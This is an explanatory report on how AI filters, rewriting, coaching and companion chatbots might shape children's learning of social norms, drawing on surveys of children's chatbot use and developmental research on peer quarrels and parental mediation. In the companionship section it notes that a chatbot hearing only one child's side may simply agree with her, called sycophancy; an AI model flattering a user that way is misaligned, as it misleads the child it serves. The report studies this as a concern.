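# How AI That Constrains Children's Behaviour Affects Their Learning of Social Norms

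## Kinds of AI mediation and how children learn norms

AI mediation means that an AI system acts between a child and other people, or takes another person's place, and so shapes what the child says, sees or does. Examples include chat filters in games, homework tutors, companion chatbots and talking toys. Many of these systems also constrain behaviour, which here means making an act impossible, harder or invisible to others.

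Social norms are shared expectations about how people ought to behave, which a group upholds through approval and disapproval. Psychologists have long studied how children learn these norms, mostly by observing children as they interact with other people. Much less is known about what happens when software handles part of the interaction. This may affect which norms a child learns, as well as the child's creativity and agency (the capacity to set goals, start actions and see their effects).

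### One quarrel, six kinds of mediation

In a hypothetical case, two ten-year-olds, Joe and Hannah, are building a bridge together in an online game and have agreed to take turns placing blocks. Joe takes two turns in a row, and Hannah types that he is a stupid cheat. What happens next depends on the software.

Under *blocking*, the message never reaches Joe. Hannah sees a row of hash signs, or a notice that she has broken the chat rules. Her insult and her complaint were in the same sentence, so the filter stopped both, and Joe does not find out that she is angry or that she thinks he cheated.

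Under *rewriting*, Joe receives a milder message, perhaps a request to wait for his turn. (The gaming platform Roblox already rewrites some chat.) This time the complaint reaches him, but he is answering words that Hannah did not choose. Unless the game shows her the change, she may take his calm reply as a reply to the insult.

With a *warning*, Hannah sees a notice that her message could hurt someone, and she decides whether to send, edit or delete it. The extra click makes sending slightly harder, so even a warning is a mild constraint.

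*Coaching* requires more effort from Hannah. The system prompts her to work out what Joe did, why it bothered her and what she wants from him, and then she writes a new message herself. An AI tutor that gives hints and lets the child find the answer works similarly.

*Separation* keeps the two apart. The game mutes each for the other or moves one to another server, and the quarrel stops without either settling it. Settings that let a child chat only with approved contacts are also a form of separation, since they can prevent the quarrel from starting.

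With *companionship*, Hannah closes the game and complains to a chatbot. She can say whatever she likes, so the AI may not constrain her behaviour at all, but Joe is no longer part of the conversation. The chatbot has only her side of the story and may simply agree with her, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

For younger children, the companion may be a toy. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes a five-year-old and a six-year-old who named their AI stuffed animal Gremmy, put it to bed among the other toys and kept coming back to talk to it. Such a toy can listen, remember, praise and disagree, but it has no needs or feelings, so a child never has to comfort it or make up with it after a fight.

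The six kinds of mediation differ mainly in how much of Joe's real reaction reaches Hannah. Psychologists call a response that depends on what a person did contingent feedback. If Joe reads the insult, he might log off, insult her back, or explain that he lost count, and any of these would teach Hannah something about how her words affect people. If she ignores a warning and sends the insult, she gets his full reaction. She also gets his reaction after coaching or rewriting, but with rewriting he is reacting to a message she didn't write. With blocking, separation or companionship, she gets nothing from Joe, although the software may give its own feedback.

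Blocking also spares Joe an insult, and for a child who faces abuse every evening, that protection matters more than what the sender learns. Real products combine different kinds of mediation. A game might block slurs, warn about milder insults and separate players who keep fighting.

### How many children use chatbots and companions

Surveys can measure children's use of chatbots and AI companions because children knowingly open them. Children are much less able to report how often a filter has dropped or changed their messages, since they may not know it happened.

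Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) gives the most detailed picture of children's AI use in the United States. The organisation, which campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and asked which types of AI they had ever used. Overall, 67% said they had used a chatbot, and among those aged 9 to 12 the figure was 58%.

Later in the year Common Sense Media (2026) published a separate survey of 1,211 children in the same age range about free-time use of chatbots and companions. The share of 9- to 12-year-olds who had used one was a little under half, probably because the question left out schoolwork. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) breaks the result down by age: 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. The most popular chatbots officially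 require users to be at least 13.

Other surveys give higher or lower figures, depending on whom they asked and how. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a JED Foundation survey of 5,500 US school pupils aged 9 to 17, of whom 90% had used a chatbot. A Pew Research Center poll of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 put the figure at 64%, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom published new figures in November 2026 in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the previous six months.

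Regular use is a better guide than "ever used" to what could affect development, because "ever used" includes a child who tried ChatGPT once. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports Pew's finding that 48% of teens use chatbots several times a week or more.

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of US teenagers in a 2025 survey had used AI companions. About half counted as regular users, but CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* notes that this meant using them only a few times a month or more.

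| Survey | Country and ages | What the question covered | Any use | Regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US, 9–17 | Chatbots, for any purpose | 67% ever | 52% at least weekly, but for any kind of AI |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | US, 9–17 | Chatbots and companions in free time | 65% ever | At least weekly: 47% of teens, 26% of ages 9–12 |
| Pew, via Scientific American and Engadget, autumn 2025 | US, 13–17 | Chatbots | 64% ever | 48% several times a week or more |
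| Ofcom, via Telecompaper, November 2026 | UK, 11–17 | Chatbots | 81% in the last six months | 35% of child users daily |
| Common Sense Media, via CSBA, 2025 | US, 13–17 | AI companions | 72% ever | 52% a few times a month or more, 13% daily |

The 72% figure is probably too high. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that the researcher Jacqueline Nesi thinks the numbers may be slightly inflated if teenagers counted any chatbot as a companion, even though the survey gave a clear definition. It is also hard to see how 72% of American teenagers could have used a companion in 2025 if, as Pew found, only 64% had used any chatbot.

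Far fewer children report using chatbots for conversation or company than report using them at all. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% of US teenagers had ever used a chatbot for casual conversation. In the UK, Ofcom (2026) found in May that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". In November, it found that 9% of chatbot users in that age range had used one for company.

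Common Sense Media asked a broader question and got a higher figure, with 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 saying they had discussed feelings or personal problems with an AI. Only 13% of users did so at least weekly, or about 11% of all the children surveyed. In another 2026 finding from the same children, 56% said they would take a personal problem to a trusted adult first, 32% to a friend and just 5% to a chatbot.

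So most children in these age groups have tried a chatbot, about half of US teenagers use one every week, and roughly one child in ten regularly brings it personal matters like Hannah's. This last group is the one in which AI companionship could plausibly change how children learn to deal with people. Lonely children are also more likely to be in it. In the Common Sense Media survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed personal problems with an AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. A single survey cannot establish whether loneliness leads children to use AI or using AI makes them lonelier.

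### How children learn norms

Children seem to have some sensitivity to conformity before they can talk. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024), 11-month-olds watched animations in which one character knocked two balls together and a second copied it and got a friendly welcome. A third character then either did the same or threw the balls in the air, and the first two either welcomed it or turned away angrily. The infants' pupils widened more, a sign of surprise, when the pair rejected a character that had copied them or welcomed one that had not.

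The effect was medium to large and did not appear in control animations where objects moved by themselves. But the infants' looking times, another planned measure of surprise, showed no such difference, and the sample was only about thirty babies. The study is decent evidence that infants link conformity with approval, but it does not establish whether they think anyone *ought* to conform, an objection Köster and Hepach discuss themselves.

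The evidence is much firmer at age three, because children object aloud when someone breaks a norm. In the usual experiment, an adult does something arbitrary with an unfamiliar object once, and then a puppet does something different with it. Three-year-olds protest, and Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, quote a typical example: "This is how it is done!" The adult does not have to teach anything or use words like "should". In one study the paper reviews, three-year-olds learned a rule just from seeing a confident adult who was not performing for them. However, children enforce new conventions more readily when they learned them from an adult than from another child, and from a reliable person than from an unreliable one.

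The child in these experiments is usually a bystander unaffected by the puppet's mistake, so the protest cannot be plain self-interest. Children also protest as partners. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions* (Tomasello, 2023) reports that when two children have agreed to do something together and one fails to keep to it, the other complains using words like "must" and "should". Children also give warning when they have to break off a joint activity, and often apologise afterwards. On this account, Hannah's message is a badly worded but ordinary protest against a partner who broke an agreement.

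*The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) reports from a review of earlier work that, by five, children invent rules when they play a new cooperative game. They also object to rule-breaking in a competitive game, even when the breach would have helped them. Inventing a rule is a different skill from copying an adult. Joe and Hannah made their turn-taking rule themselves and could have changed it.

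Differences between societies start to grow when children are about seven to ten. Researchers often track them with the Dictator Game, in which a child decides how to divide something with another person who has no say. In the simplest version, the child picks one of two divisions. German children aged 6 to 9 were more likely to share in this game when the experimenter told them to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they wished. They evidently knew a norm that they did not always follow.

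Lew-Levy and colleagues used the game in two villages in the Republic of the Congo where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. The BaYaka hold that anyone may ask for a share of what a person has. Among the Bandongo, goods belong to the family, and families mostly barter or sell to one another. Children acquired the norms for sharing within their own group and across groups in middle childhood. The researchers had expected children to match adults' choices earlier when sharing within their own group, since exchange between the groups becomes common only in adolescence.

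The same study asked 66 adults how they had learned to share. They named parents and peers among their sources. Bandongo adults mostly recalled instruction, while BaYaka adults mostly recalled watching and imitating. Childhood memories are weak evidence of how people learned, but observations of children are consistent with them. BaYaka children at play have carefully handed out tiny portions of food to one another, much as adults do.

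At ten, Joe and Hannah are at an age when children take on their own community's norms, partly from each other. That is some reason to care about how software affects a quarrel between them. These experiments don't measure that effect directly, because the models children learned from and the partners they interacted with were people or puppets operated by people. A three-year-old who prefers an adult's rule to another child's may give a chatbot's rule more or less weight than either.

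Organisations that write about children and AI have paid little attention to this subject. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that, in a review of more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports from 2020 to 2025, only about 5% looked at how AI affects the way relationships form. Those are mostly policy documents, so the figure is weak evidence of how many experiments exist.

### Convention and moral rule

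A convention is a rule that could have been different, such as greeting people with a bow rather than a handshake, or driving on the left rather than the right. A moral rule, such as the rule against hitting, concerns harm, fairness or rights. The standard test of whether a child sees the difference is to describe a breach and ask whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. A child who sees the difference will answer that calling the teacher by her first name would be fine with her permission, but that hitting a classmate would still be wrong.

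According to Jensen and colleagues, by the age of three or four children judge moral breaches to be more serious than breaches of convention and more deserving of punishment. They also think the wrongness of a moral breach depends less on the setting or on what an authority permits. Many interview studies have found this pattern, and children's behaviour fits these judgements. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet destroys someone's property, and children of three and five will take a stolen object away from a puppet thief.

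Researchers disagree about why the difference exists. Some think children have two separate domains of social knowledge. Others think some norms come with stronger feelings, which would explain why people can treat a merely disgusting act as morally wrong. The teacher question is useful either way, because it tests only whether children think a rule depends on permission.

The game quarrel involves both kinds of rule. Changing turns after every block is a convention, because Joe and Hannah could have agreed on three blocks each instead. Breaking the agreement to get ahead is unfair, and calling someone a stupid cheat can hurt them, so both are moral matters. A list of banned words is harder to classify, because the same word can be cruel in one group of friends and a joke in another.

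A study of chat filters could adapt the question by asking children whether it would be all right to call Joe a name if the filter let it through. A child who says yes has learned what the filter permits, while one who says no because it would hurt Joe holds a rule that doesn't depend on the filter. The second child is closer to internalisation, which means following a rule because one accepts it, and so keeping to it even when nobody is watching or enforcing it.

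### Measuring norm learning, agency and creativity

Measuring norm learning takes several tests. Interviews show whether a child knows a rule and why the child thinks it holds. Counting protests shows whether the child will enforce the rule, and sharing games show whether the child follows it even when that means giving something up. To test internalisation, researchers have to leave a child alone with a temptation, or at least remove whatever was enforcing the rule. Studies of AI must also test carry-over, which is whether the child applies the norm with people when the AI is absent. Results on these measures can differ, as they did for the German children who knew they ought to share. A drop in insults while a filter is running is therefore weak evidence that children have learned a norm.

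Researchers measure agency with questionnaires about whether children feel their actions are their own choice, or by observing who starts an activity, who sets its goal and how long a child keeps going without help. Surveys of AI use measure something similar when they include questions about dependence. In the Common Sense Media survey, 16% of the children who used AI for homework said they had difficulty starting or finishing homework without it, as did 28% of those who used it for homework every day. These figures may not reflect a loss of agency, because children who found it hard to focus on school assignments were also more likely to use AI for schoolwork every week (56% compared with 45%), so some of them may have had the difficulty first.

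Creativity means producing ideas or things that are both new and fitting. In the common tests, a child has a few minutes to think of unusual uses for an object such as a brick, and is scored on how many ideas they have and how rare those ideas are. These scores measure newness better than fit, since a rare idea can be useless. Some researchers instead have judges rate finished stories or drawings, which measures both but takes longer and depends on the judges' taste. AI adds another problem, because a judge who sees only the finished work cannot tell how much of it the child thought up. In the Common Sense Media survey, three in four of the AI users had made images, videos, stories, music or apps with it.

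## The case that children learn norms by making and breaking them

According to one long-standing view, children learn to be fair through quarrels like Joe and Hannah's, and software that ends the quarrel keeps them from learning from it. The view goes back to *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), in which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that children have two moralities, one they receive from adults and one they work out with each other.

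### Piaget and the game of marbles

Piaget studied marbles because adults had little to do with the game. He asked Swiss boys to teach him to play, then asked where the rules came from and whether a boy could invent a new one.

Boys of about five copied older players, but each played in his own way, and two boys playing together could both say they had won. From about seven, boys tried to agree on common rules, although they might still describe the rules differently to Piaget. By eleven or twelve, they knew a detailed set of rules and enjoyed arguing about its finer points.

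The younger boys constantly broke the rules, yet they thought the rules came from their fathers or from God and that nobody could change them. The older boys kept to the rules much more carefully, even though they thought children had made them and could change them if every player agreed.

Piaget explained this by two kinds of respect. Small children look up to adults, who do not defer to them in return. He called this unilateral respect, and it makes an adult's command feel binding even when the child cannot see the reason for it. Piaget summed up this morality as "Right is to obey the will of the adult." The rule against lying then seems like a fact of nature to the child, and even an innocent mistake can count as a lie.

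Respect between equals is mutual. Neither child can give the other orders, so each has to consider what the other wants if the game is to go on. Piaget wrote that fairness requires "a long reciprocal education of the children by each other". His interviews about hitting back illustrate how this might work. Six- and seven-year-olds called it naughty, although they did it all the time, while ten-year-olds thought it was fair. One ten-year-old boy went further and preferred forgiveness, because "there is no end" to revenge.

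Piaget allowed for an intermediate phase, close to what psychologists now call internalisation, in which a child thinks lying is wrong even if nobody punishes it. He considered this phase only halfway to a morality of the child's own, which begins when the child sees that friends need to be able to trust what they tell each other. He thought adults could help a great deal if they treated children as partners and taught by example, but he denied that authority alone could produce a sense of justice.

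The marbles study fits this theory but cannot establish it. Older boys had more practice dealing with equals, but they could also reason better, and comparing age groups cannot show which made the difference. The ages of the players do favour Piaget's explanation. Swiss boys gave up marbles in their early teens, so the twelve-year-olds, who treated the rules as their own, had no older players to defer to.

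### Gray and the freedom to quit

Piaget's theory does not explain why a stronger child would treat a weaker one as an equal. Peter Gray, an American psychologist who studies play, thinks the stronger child does so because the weaker one can leave.

*Play as a Foundation for Hunter-Gatherer Social Existence* (Gray, 2009) describes an imagined neighbourhood baseball game with no coach or umpire. The best pitcher shares the position with others who want to pitch. Pitchers throw more softly to a small beginner. If the ball keeps landing in a neighbour's yard, the players might make the best batters use one hand. Anyone can propose such a rule, but a majority vote isn't enough to adopt it, because players who can't accept it may quit, and if too many quit, the game ends.

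Gray's later essay, *When Children Play, They Follow the Golden Rules of Fairness* (2019), reduces the argument to two children: "I must treat you fairly or you will quit". Children who end up alone often enough learn to be fair, even if at first they only wanted to keep playing. Similarly, a child who hits too hard in a play fight has to apologise quickly, and the other child usually accepts because both want to continue. Gray adds that children learn to act on what a playmate wants, which is harder than guessing what they themselves would want.

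Gray uses the baseball game as an illustration, but the main evidence comes from anthropologists' accounts of hunter-gatherer bands, whose members could leave at any time, shared food and made decisions by consensus. Gray deliberately considered only egalitarian bands and left out hunter-gatherer societies with inherited status. The similarity between these bands and playgroups is weak evidence that the freedom to quit teaches children fairness.

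The argument also assumes that losing a playmate hurts. Roblox has 100 million daily users, according to Penn State's *Sibling and friend game time key to keeping children safe*, so Joe could replace Hannah there within seconds. If they are strangers rather than classmates, he has very little reason to make up with her.

### From breach to repair

Piaget and Gray together suggest a sequence of four steps:

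1. **Breach:** Joe takes two turns in a row.
2. **Protest:** Hannah objects.
3. **Effect:** Joe sees that she is angry and might stop playing.
4. **Repair:** Joe apologises or gives up a turn, or the two agree on a new rule, such as three blocks each.

After enough quarrels of this kind, Joe should understand what turn-taking is for and know that he can change the rule by asking. But Hannah's message calling him a stupid cheat both protested his rule-breaking and broke a rule itself, so the same software can affect the two children differently.

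| Mediation | What Joe misses after his extra turn | What Hannah misses after her insult |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Protest, effect and probably repair | Protest, effect and repair, because Joe never sees the insult |
| Rewriting | Part of the effect, because the new wording hides her anger | Joe's protest at the insult, and its effect on him |
| Warning | Nothing if she sends the message; the protest if she deletes it | Nothing if she sends it; the whole sequence if she deletes it |
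| Coaching | Little, though the protest is calmer | The whole sequence, because she doesn't send the insult |
| Separation | Repair, and the protest too if the mute comes early | Repair, and usually Joe's protest |
| Companionship | Protest and repair; he sees only that she has left | Protest, effect and repair |

On this view, blocking and companionship interfere most with children's learning. Coaching interferes least, since Hannah still has to raise her complaint with Joe and settle it with him. A warning leaves the sequence intact only when the child ignores it, which is a problem for the argument that warnings both reduce insults and let children learn from them.

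Some writers already apply this argument to AI companions. In the opinion piece *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, Grindal, president of the research organisation SRI Education, warns that young children who rely on companions that "never say no" may miss out on friction with other people and on repairing relationships afterwards.

### Children's quarrels with and without adults

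The sequence matters only if children protest to one another and settle their disputes. Researchers have mostly looked for this in preschools, where quarrels are frequent and easy to film.

In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (1976), the American psychologists Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel reported early results from four preschools in California, with children aged three to five. During two 90-minute visits to each school, an observer recorded every breach of a rule and who responded to it. A judge who did not know the hypothesis then sorted the 98 breaches into 48 moral ones, such as hitting or taking a toy, and 50 conventional ones, such as making a mess or skipping rope indoors. A second researcher interviewed children who had seen 46 of these events, and the children's view of the rule matched the judge's classification in 43 cases.

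Other children responded to most of the moral breaches. In 62.5% only a child responded, almost always the victim, and in another 20% both a child and an adult did. The responses were often emotional, with crying or angry commands, and a third of the time they were physical, such as hitting back. Adults handled nearly all the breaches of convention. Children responded to four of the 50, and in three of those they were copying what an adult had said.

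This is good evidence that victims give a child immediate feedback about harm, although the study did not test whether the child who caused the harm learned from it. The findings also suggest that the case for peer learning is stronger for moral rules than for conventions. But most of the conventions in the study were the school's own, and children may defend a rule more readily when they made it themselves, as Joe and Hannah did.

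Turiel later worked with Melanie Killen to study how children behave when adults are absent. *Prince Kropotkin's Ghost* (American Scientist, 2002), which Killen wrote with a primatologist, describes how she and Turiel left groups of three four-year-olds in a room with toys for 15 minutes and filmed them. In one session, Ruth wanted a green toy person that Michael was holding, and Lily complained that she had no toy people at all. Ruth worked out a series of swaps that would leave everyone with one. Michael threatened to withhold a birthday invitation, then gave up a different toy person on the condition that they could trade again the next day.

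Killen and Turiel examined more than 2,000 conversations between children playing without adults. The children suggested and negotiated more often than they commanded or insisted. There was much less give and take when the same children played with a teacher present. They asked the teacher to step in, threatened each other with involving the teacher, or dropped the matter.

This finding is the most relevant to AI mediation because it suggests that an authority's presence alone can change a quarrel. But American Scientist gives no figures for the drop and does not report whether the setting was otherwise the same. In a classroom with more children and toys, a child would have other reasons to abandon an argument.

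A larger study, the dissertation *Teacher Interventions in the Peer Conflicts of Preschool Children*, measured how often teachers step in. Researchers filmed 400 children aged two to four in 25 classrooms, for up to ten minutes each, and analysed the first conflict in each child's recording. Teachers intervened in 31.4% of the 322 conflicts. They left the children to handle the rest, though some of these may have ended with the stronger child keeping the toy. Teachers seldom mediated (helped the children find their own solution), and did so least with four-year-olds, who were presumably the most capable of it. Teachers' methods varied with how much education they had, but not with what the children were doing.

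Preschool children can often negotiate, and teachers who intervene usually take over, but that doesn't settle whether teachers should stay out. Roseth, Pellegrini and colleagues (2008), in *Teacher intervention and U.S. preschoolers' natural conflict resolution after aggressive competition*, describe a field divided between people who want children to resolve conflicts alone and people who think adults teach them how.

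Research at home gives the second group some support. Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999) studied quarrels between siblings and found that more conflict followed when parents did nothing, especially in younger pairs, although older siblings were less close when their mothers stepped in. The first finding is a problem for Gray's claim that adult interventions "usually hinder more than they help", at least for small children. He could reply that siblings cannot quit. He wrote in 2009 that more powerful players could dominate a game if players had to stay in it, and a four-year-old who lives with a seven-year-old is in roughly that position. The reply is reasonable, but it means his argument does not cover one of the most common settings in which children quarrel.

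### Bullies, stages and cultures

Children also learn bad norms from each other. In *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, Haun and Tomasello tested 24 groups of four-year-olds, having three children in each group give a plainly wrong answer aloud before the fourth answered. The fourth child often gave the same wrong answer. A follow-up with 18 more groups found that the children had changed only what they said in public, not their real opinion. Piaget blamed adults for obedience without understanding, but in this experiment other children produced something very similar.

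The freedom to quit can also make play unfair. Michael's threat about his birthday party worked on the same principle as Gray's baseball game, since he made his company conditional. A popular child can get an unfair share by threatening to leave, but the threat won't help a child nobody would miss. Gray himself describes players mocking a show-off to bring them down a peg, and children might do the same to a child who is merely different.

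Online play adds risks from strangers and from the games themselves. Penn State researchers interviewed 26 children aged 7 to 15 who played games such as Roblox and Minecraft, and found that some user-made games presented violence and even terrorism as normal. The children also got useful help from siblings and friends, who warned them about scams they might not have mentioned to their parents. With so few children, and a parent present at each interview, the study can show that such games and such help exist but not how common they are.

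Piaget's answer to the problem of bullies is that, among small children, the authority of older ones outweighs equality, so a bully's followers are under constraint just as a strict parent's children are. Gray's is that bullying is less common wherever people are free to leave. Both answers limit the theory to groups of rough equals who can leave. The reasoning could also become circular, because a defender could explain any cruel playgroup by saying that its members were never really equal. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure equality and freedom to leave before they look at how the children behave.

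The revision of Piaget's stages weakens the case less. Piaget thought that children consider whatever an adult commands to be just until they are seven or eight, but children of three or four already tend to pass the teacher-permission test described earlier. Nucci and Turiel also objected that Piaget treated convention as an immature form of morality, when children seem to learn the two separately and from different people. But they agreed with him that other children's reactions are especially important for learning about harm. Their revision places that learning at an earlier age and means that the argument no longer covers many conventions.

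Cultural differences are harder to explain away. The BaYaka and Bandongo adults described earlier mostly recalled learning to share by imitation or instruction. If both groups grow up to follow their own sharing norms, children can learn norms without much self-government. A defender could cite a comparison, described in American Scientist, of Russian, American, Italian, Swedish and Kalmyk children, who made peace after fights in many ways, including hugs, rhymes and the help of a third child. That is evidence that peacemaking is widespread, but adults may have taught much of it.

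### Two predictions about AI mediation

None of these studies followed children long enough to show whether those who settled more quarrels became fairer people. Researchers could, however, test the view's predictions about AI.

One prediction of this view is that blocking insults will leave children worse at repairing conflicts. Researchers could randomly assign pairs of ten-year-old classmates to play for several months in a game that blocks insults, or in the same game with warnings only. Each pair would then build something together in a room with no software and no adult. If the view is right, the children from the blocked game will suggest fewer compromises and more often give up or look for a teacher. If they do just as well, missing their classmates' protests at insults did them no measurable harm. They might even do better, perhaps because months without insults had made them friendlier.

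The other prediction is that an AI moderator will reduce negotiation even when it never intervenes, as a teacher's presence seemed to do in Killen and Turiel's study. To test this, children would play the same game with a visible moderator switched on in some sessions and off in others, and researchers would count how often they made suggestions and how often they threatened to report each other. The prediction fails if children negotiate just as much with the moderator on, which could easily happen, since a child who has played online for years may hardly notice a moderator.

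## The case that limits and coaching teach norms

The opposing view is that children learn most of their norms from people who already know them, and that Joe and Hannah would learn more from their quarrel if someone older helped them through it. People who hold this view can accept that children learn from each other's anger, but they argue that two ten-year-olds on their own may settle a quarrel by shouting or by letting the stronger one win, and that practising either won't make them fairer.

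### Guided practice, induction and firm limits

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, argued that children first manage a difficult task with help and later manage it alone. He thought teaching worked best on tasks a child can do only with help, a range he called the zone of proximal development. To guide Hannah through settling a quarrel, a teacher might first ask, "What did you two agree about turns, and how could you remind him?" In the next quarrel the teacher asks only, "What do you want to tell him?" Eventually the teacher says nothing, because Hannah asks herself the question. The method has failed if the teacher still has to prompt her a year later.

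The American psychologist Martin Hoffman studied what adults say after a child has hurt someone. He compared induction, which means pointing out how the act affected the other person ("Joe stopped building when you called him stupid. I think he was hurt"), with power assertion ("Do that again and you lose the tablet") and love withdrawal ("I don't want to talk to you when you're like this"). Any of these might stop the insults. But *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* explains that Hoffman thought induction did more to encourage kindness, because it makes a child feel guilty out of sympathy for the victim. That gives the child a reason to hold back even when no adult is around, whereas a threat mainly gives the child a reason to check whether an adult is watching.

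Some evidence supports the link between guilt and repair. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* describes an experiment in which toddlers believed they had broken an adult's favourite toy. Those who tried to mend it or owned up were quicker to help the adult later. Nikolić, Brummelman and colleagues (2023), in *Parental socialization of guilt and shame in early childhood*, used a similar setup with 98 Dutch children aged two to five. Children helped the adult sooner if their parents were both warm and talked a lot about what people think and feel. These are correlations, and a sympathetic child may be easier to talk to about feelings.

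Induction can also go wrong. A parent who says "After all I do for you, this is how you behave?" is talking about their own feelings and overlooking Joe's. *From parental psychological control to hidden emotional pressure* treats this as a form of psychological control, which can teach children to hide their anger or sadness to keep a parent happy.

Diana Baumrind, another American psychologist, compared styles of parenting from the 1960s onwards. She found that preschool children did best with parents who were warm, set firm limits and explained them, a style she called authoritative. Such a parent might tell Hannah, "You can be as angry with Joe as you like, but no name-calling. If it happens again, the game goes off until tomorrow. Now, what did he do?" An authoritarian parent would forbid the name-calling without explaining why, and a permissive parent would excuse it.

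Later research supports Baumrind on the direction of the effect but suggests that it is modest. *Associations of parenting dimensions and styles with externalizing problems* (2017) combined 1,435 studies of problems such as aggression and rule-breaking. Children of authoritative parents had slightly fewer of these problems, and children of permissive or authoritarian parents had more. Harsh control had the strongest association with them. Part of the pattern may reflect children's effect on their parents, since it is easier to be calm and reasonable with a child who is rarely aggressive. The research therefore weakly supports firm limits over permissiveness, and gives somewhat better support for a link between harsh control and behaviour problems.

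### Teaching mothers to mediate

The research closest to Joe and Hannah's case is an experiment on quarrels between siblings. Siddiqui and Ross, in *Mediation as a Method of Parent Intervention in Children's Disputes*, randomly assigned 48 Canadian families to a training group or a control group. The siblings were on average about eight and a half and five and a half. Mothers in the training group spent up to 90 minutes learning to mediate in four stages:

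1. Everyone agrees on ground rules, such as no interrupting.
2. Each child explains what the quarrel is about.
3. The children discuss each other's feelings and reasons.
4. The children work out a solution.

The mother runs the discussion, but the children decide how it ends.

A week later, each family discussed a recurring quarrel, such as who gets the television remote. The people coding the conversations did not know which mothers had been trained. In the training group, 19 of the 24 younger children talked about feelings, compared with 2 of 24 in the control group. The mother's idea settled the quarrel in eight control families but in only one trained family. Nearly all the families in both groups reached a compromise, so the training mostly changed who came up with the compromise and how.

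One laboratory discussion just after a mother's training can't establish a lasting change. Researchers at the same laboratory later filmed other siblings up to seven months after their parents' training, the last time with no parent taking part. The children of trained parents more often asked each other for solutions and suggested some themselves. This is fairly good evidence that children can learn a method from an adult and use it themselves, at least with a brother or sister.

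Siddiqui and Ross also describe earlier research on children's conflicts with friends. Mothers who reasoned with their children about other people's interests tended to have children who later handled these conflicts better than the children of mothers who argued from their own interests.

### Children who learn little from their peers

Many quarrels are between children who are far from equal, although the case for leaving children alone usually assumes that they are equals. In the control families, where mothers dealt with the quarrel in their usual way, the younger child's idea settled it in one family out of 24. With mediation, the younger child's idea settled it in seven families, although the older child's idea still won in 14. Kramer and colleagues found that younger pairs of siblings fought more after their parents stayed out of a conflict.

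*Themes and Theories Revisited*, a review of research on families and peers, describes a study of children whose mothers relied on commands and force. These children thought more about getting what they wanted than about the relationship, and other children disliked them. A child like this needs to practise making up after a conflict but has few willing playmates. A bullied child gets plenty of conflict, but may learn from it only that protesting doesn't work. Gray's freedom to quit is little help to either, since the disliked child has few others to play with and the bullied child may have nowhere else to go.

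An American programme called Playworks tries to improve playtime by putting a full-time coach in schools in poor areas. The coach organises games that anyone can join, teaches everyone the same rules and encourages children to settle disputes with rock-paper-scissors. Its head told Education Week (2012) that the coaches do what older children in the playground used to do. Piaget's five-year-olds learned marbles in a similar way, from older children.

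In *Impact and Implementation Findings from an Experimental Evaluation of Playworks*, Fortson, James-Burdumy and colleagues (2013) tested the programme in 29 schools, randomly assigning coaches to 17 of them. After about seven months, teachers in the schools with coaches reported less bullying and exclusion, but pupils reported no change in aggression, in how safe they felt or in how well they got on with each other. The teachers knew whether their school had a coach, so expecting an improvement may have influenced their reports. They may also have noticed exclusion that most pupils missed because it did not happen to them. The trial is weak evidence that coaching at playtime helps, and it leaves open whether the most isolated children benefited.

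### School programmes in social and emotional skills

Many schools now teach whole classes to recognise feelings, calm down and settle disagreements. Researchers usually report the results as effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. With an effect size of 0.2, the average child who had these lessons scores higher than about 58% of the children who didn't; with 0.5, higher than about 69%.

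*What we know, and what we need to find out* (Durlak, Mahoney and Boyle, 2022) reviewed 12 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) covering about a million pupils. The average effects ranged from 0.09 to 0.70 straight after the programmes, depending on the outcome and the analysis, and from 0.07 to 0.33 at later follow-ups. One of the 12, Durlak's own 2011 analysis, found an effect of 0.57 on social and emotional skills.

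A larger analysis, *The state of evidence for social and emotional learning*, pooled 424 studies from 53 countries. *Understanding the Use of Social and Emotional Learning in Elementary Schools* reports the analysis's average effect as 0.19 in the short term and 0.17 in the long term. Study quality may partly explain the difference from the older figure. Lin, Huang and Shi (2026), in *Promoting Holistic Student Development Through Universal School-Based Social-Emotional Learning in China*, found an effect of 0.56, but most of their 52 studies were small and did not assign pupils at random. They warn that this effect may not hold in ordinary schools.

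Children's behaviour matters more for norm learning than their scores on skills, and the effects on behaviour can be much weaker. *The effectiveness of Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies program* (Shi, Cheung and Ni, 2022) pooled 20 studies of one widely used programme. The effect size was 0.16 for social and emotional skills, but 0.04 for helping and sharing and 0.06 for conduct problems. Children can evidently get better at skills such as naming feelings without treating their classmates much differently.

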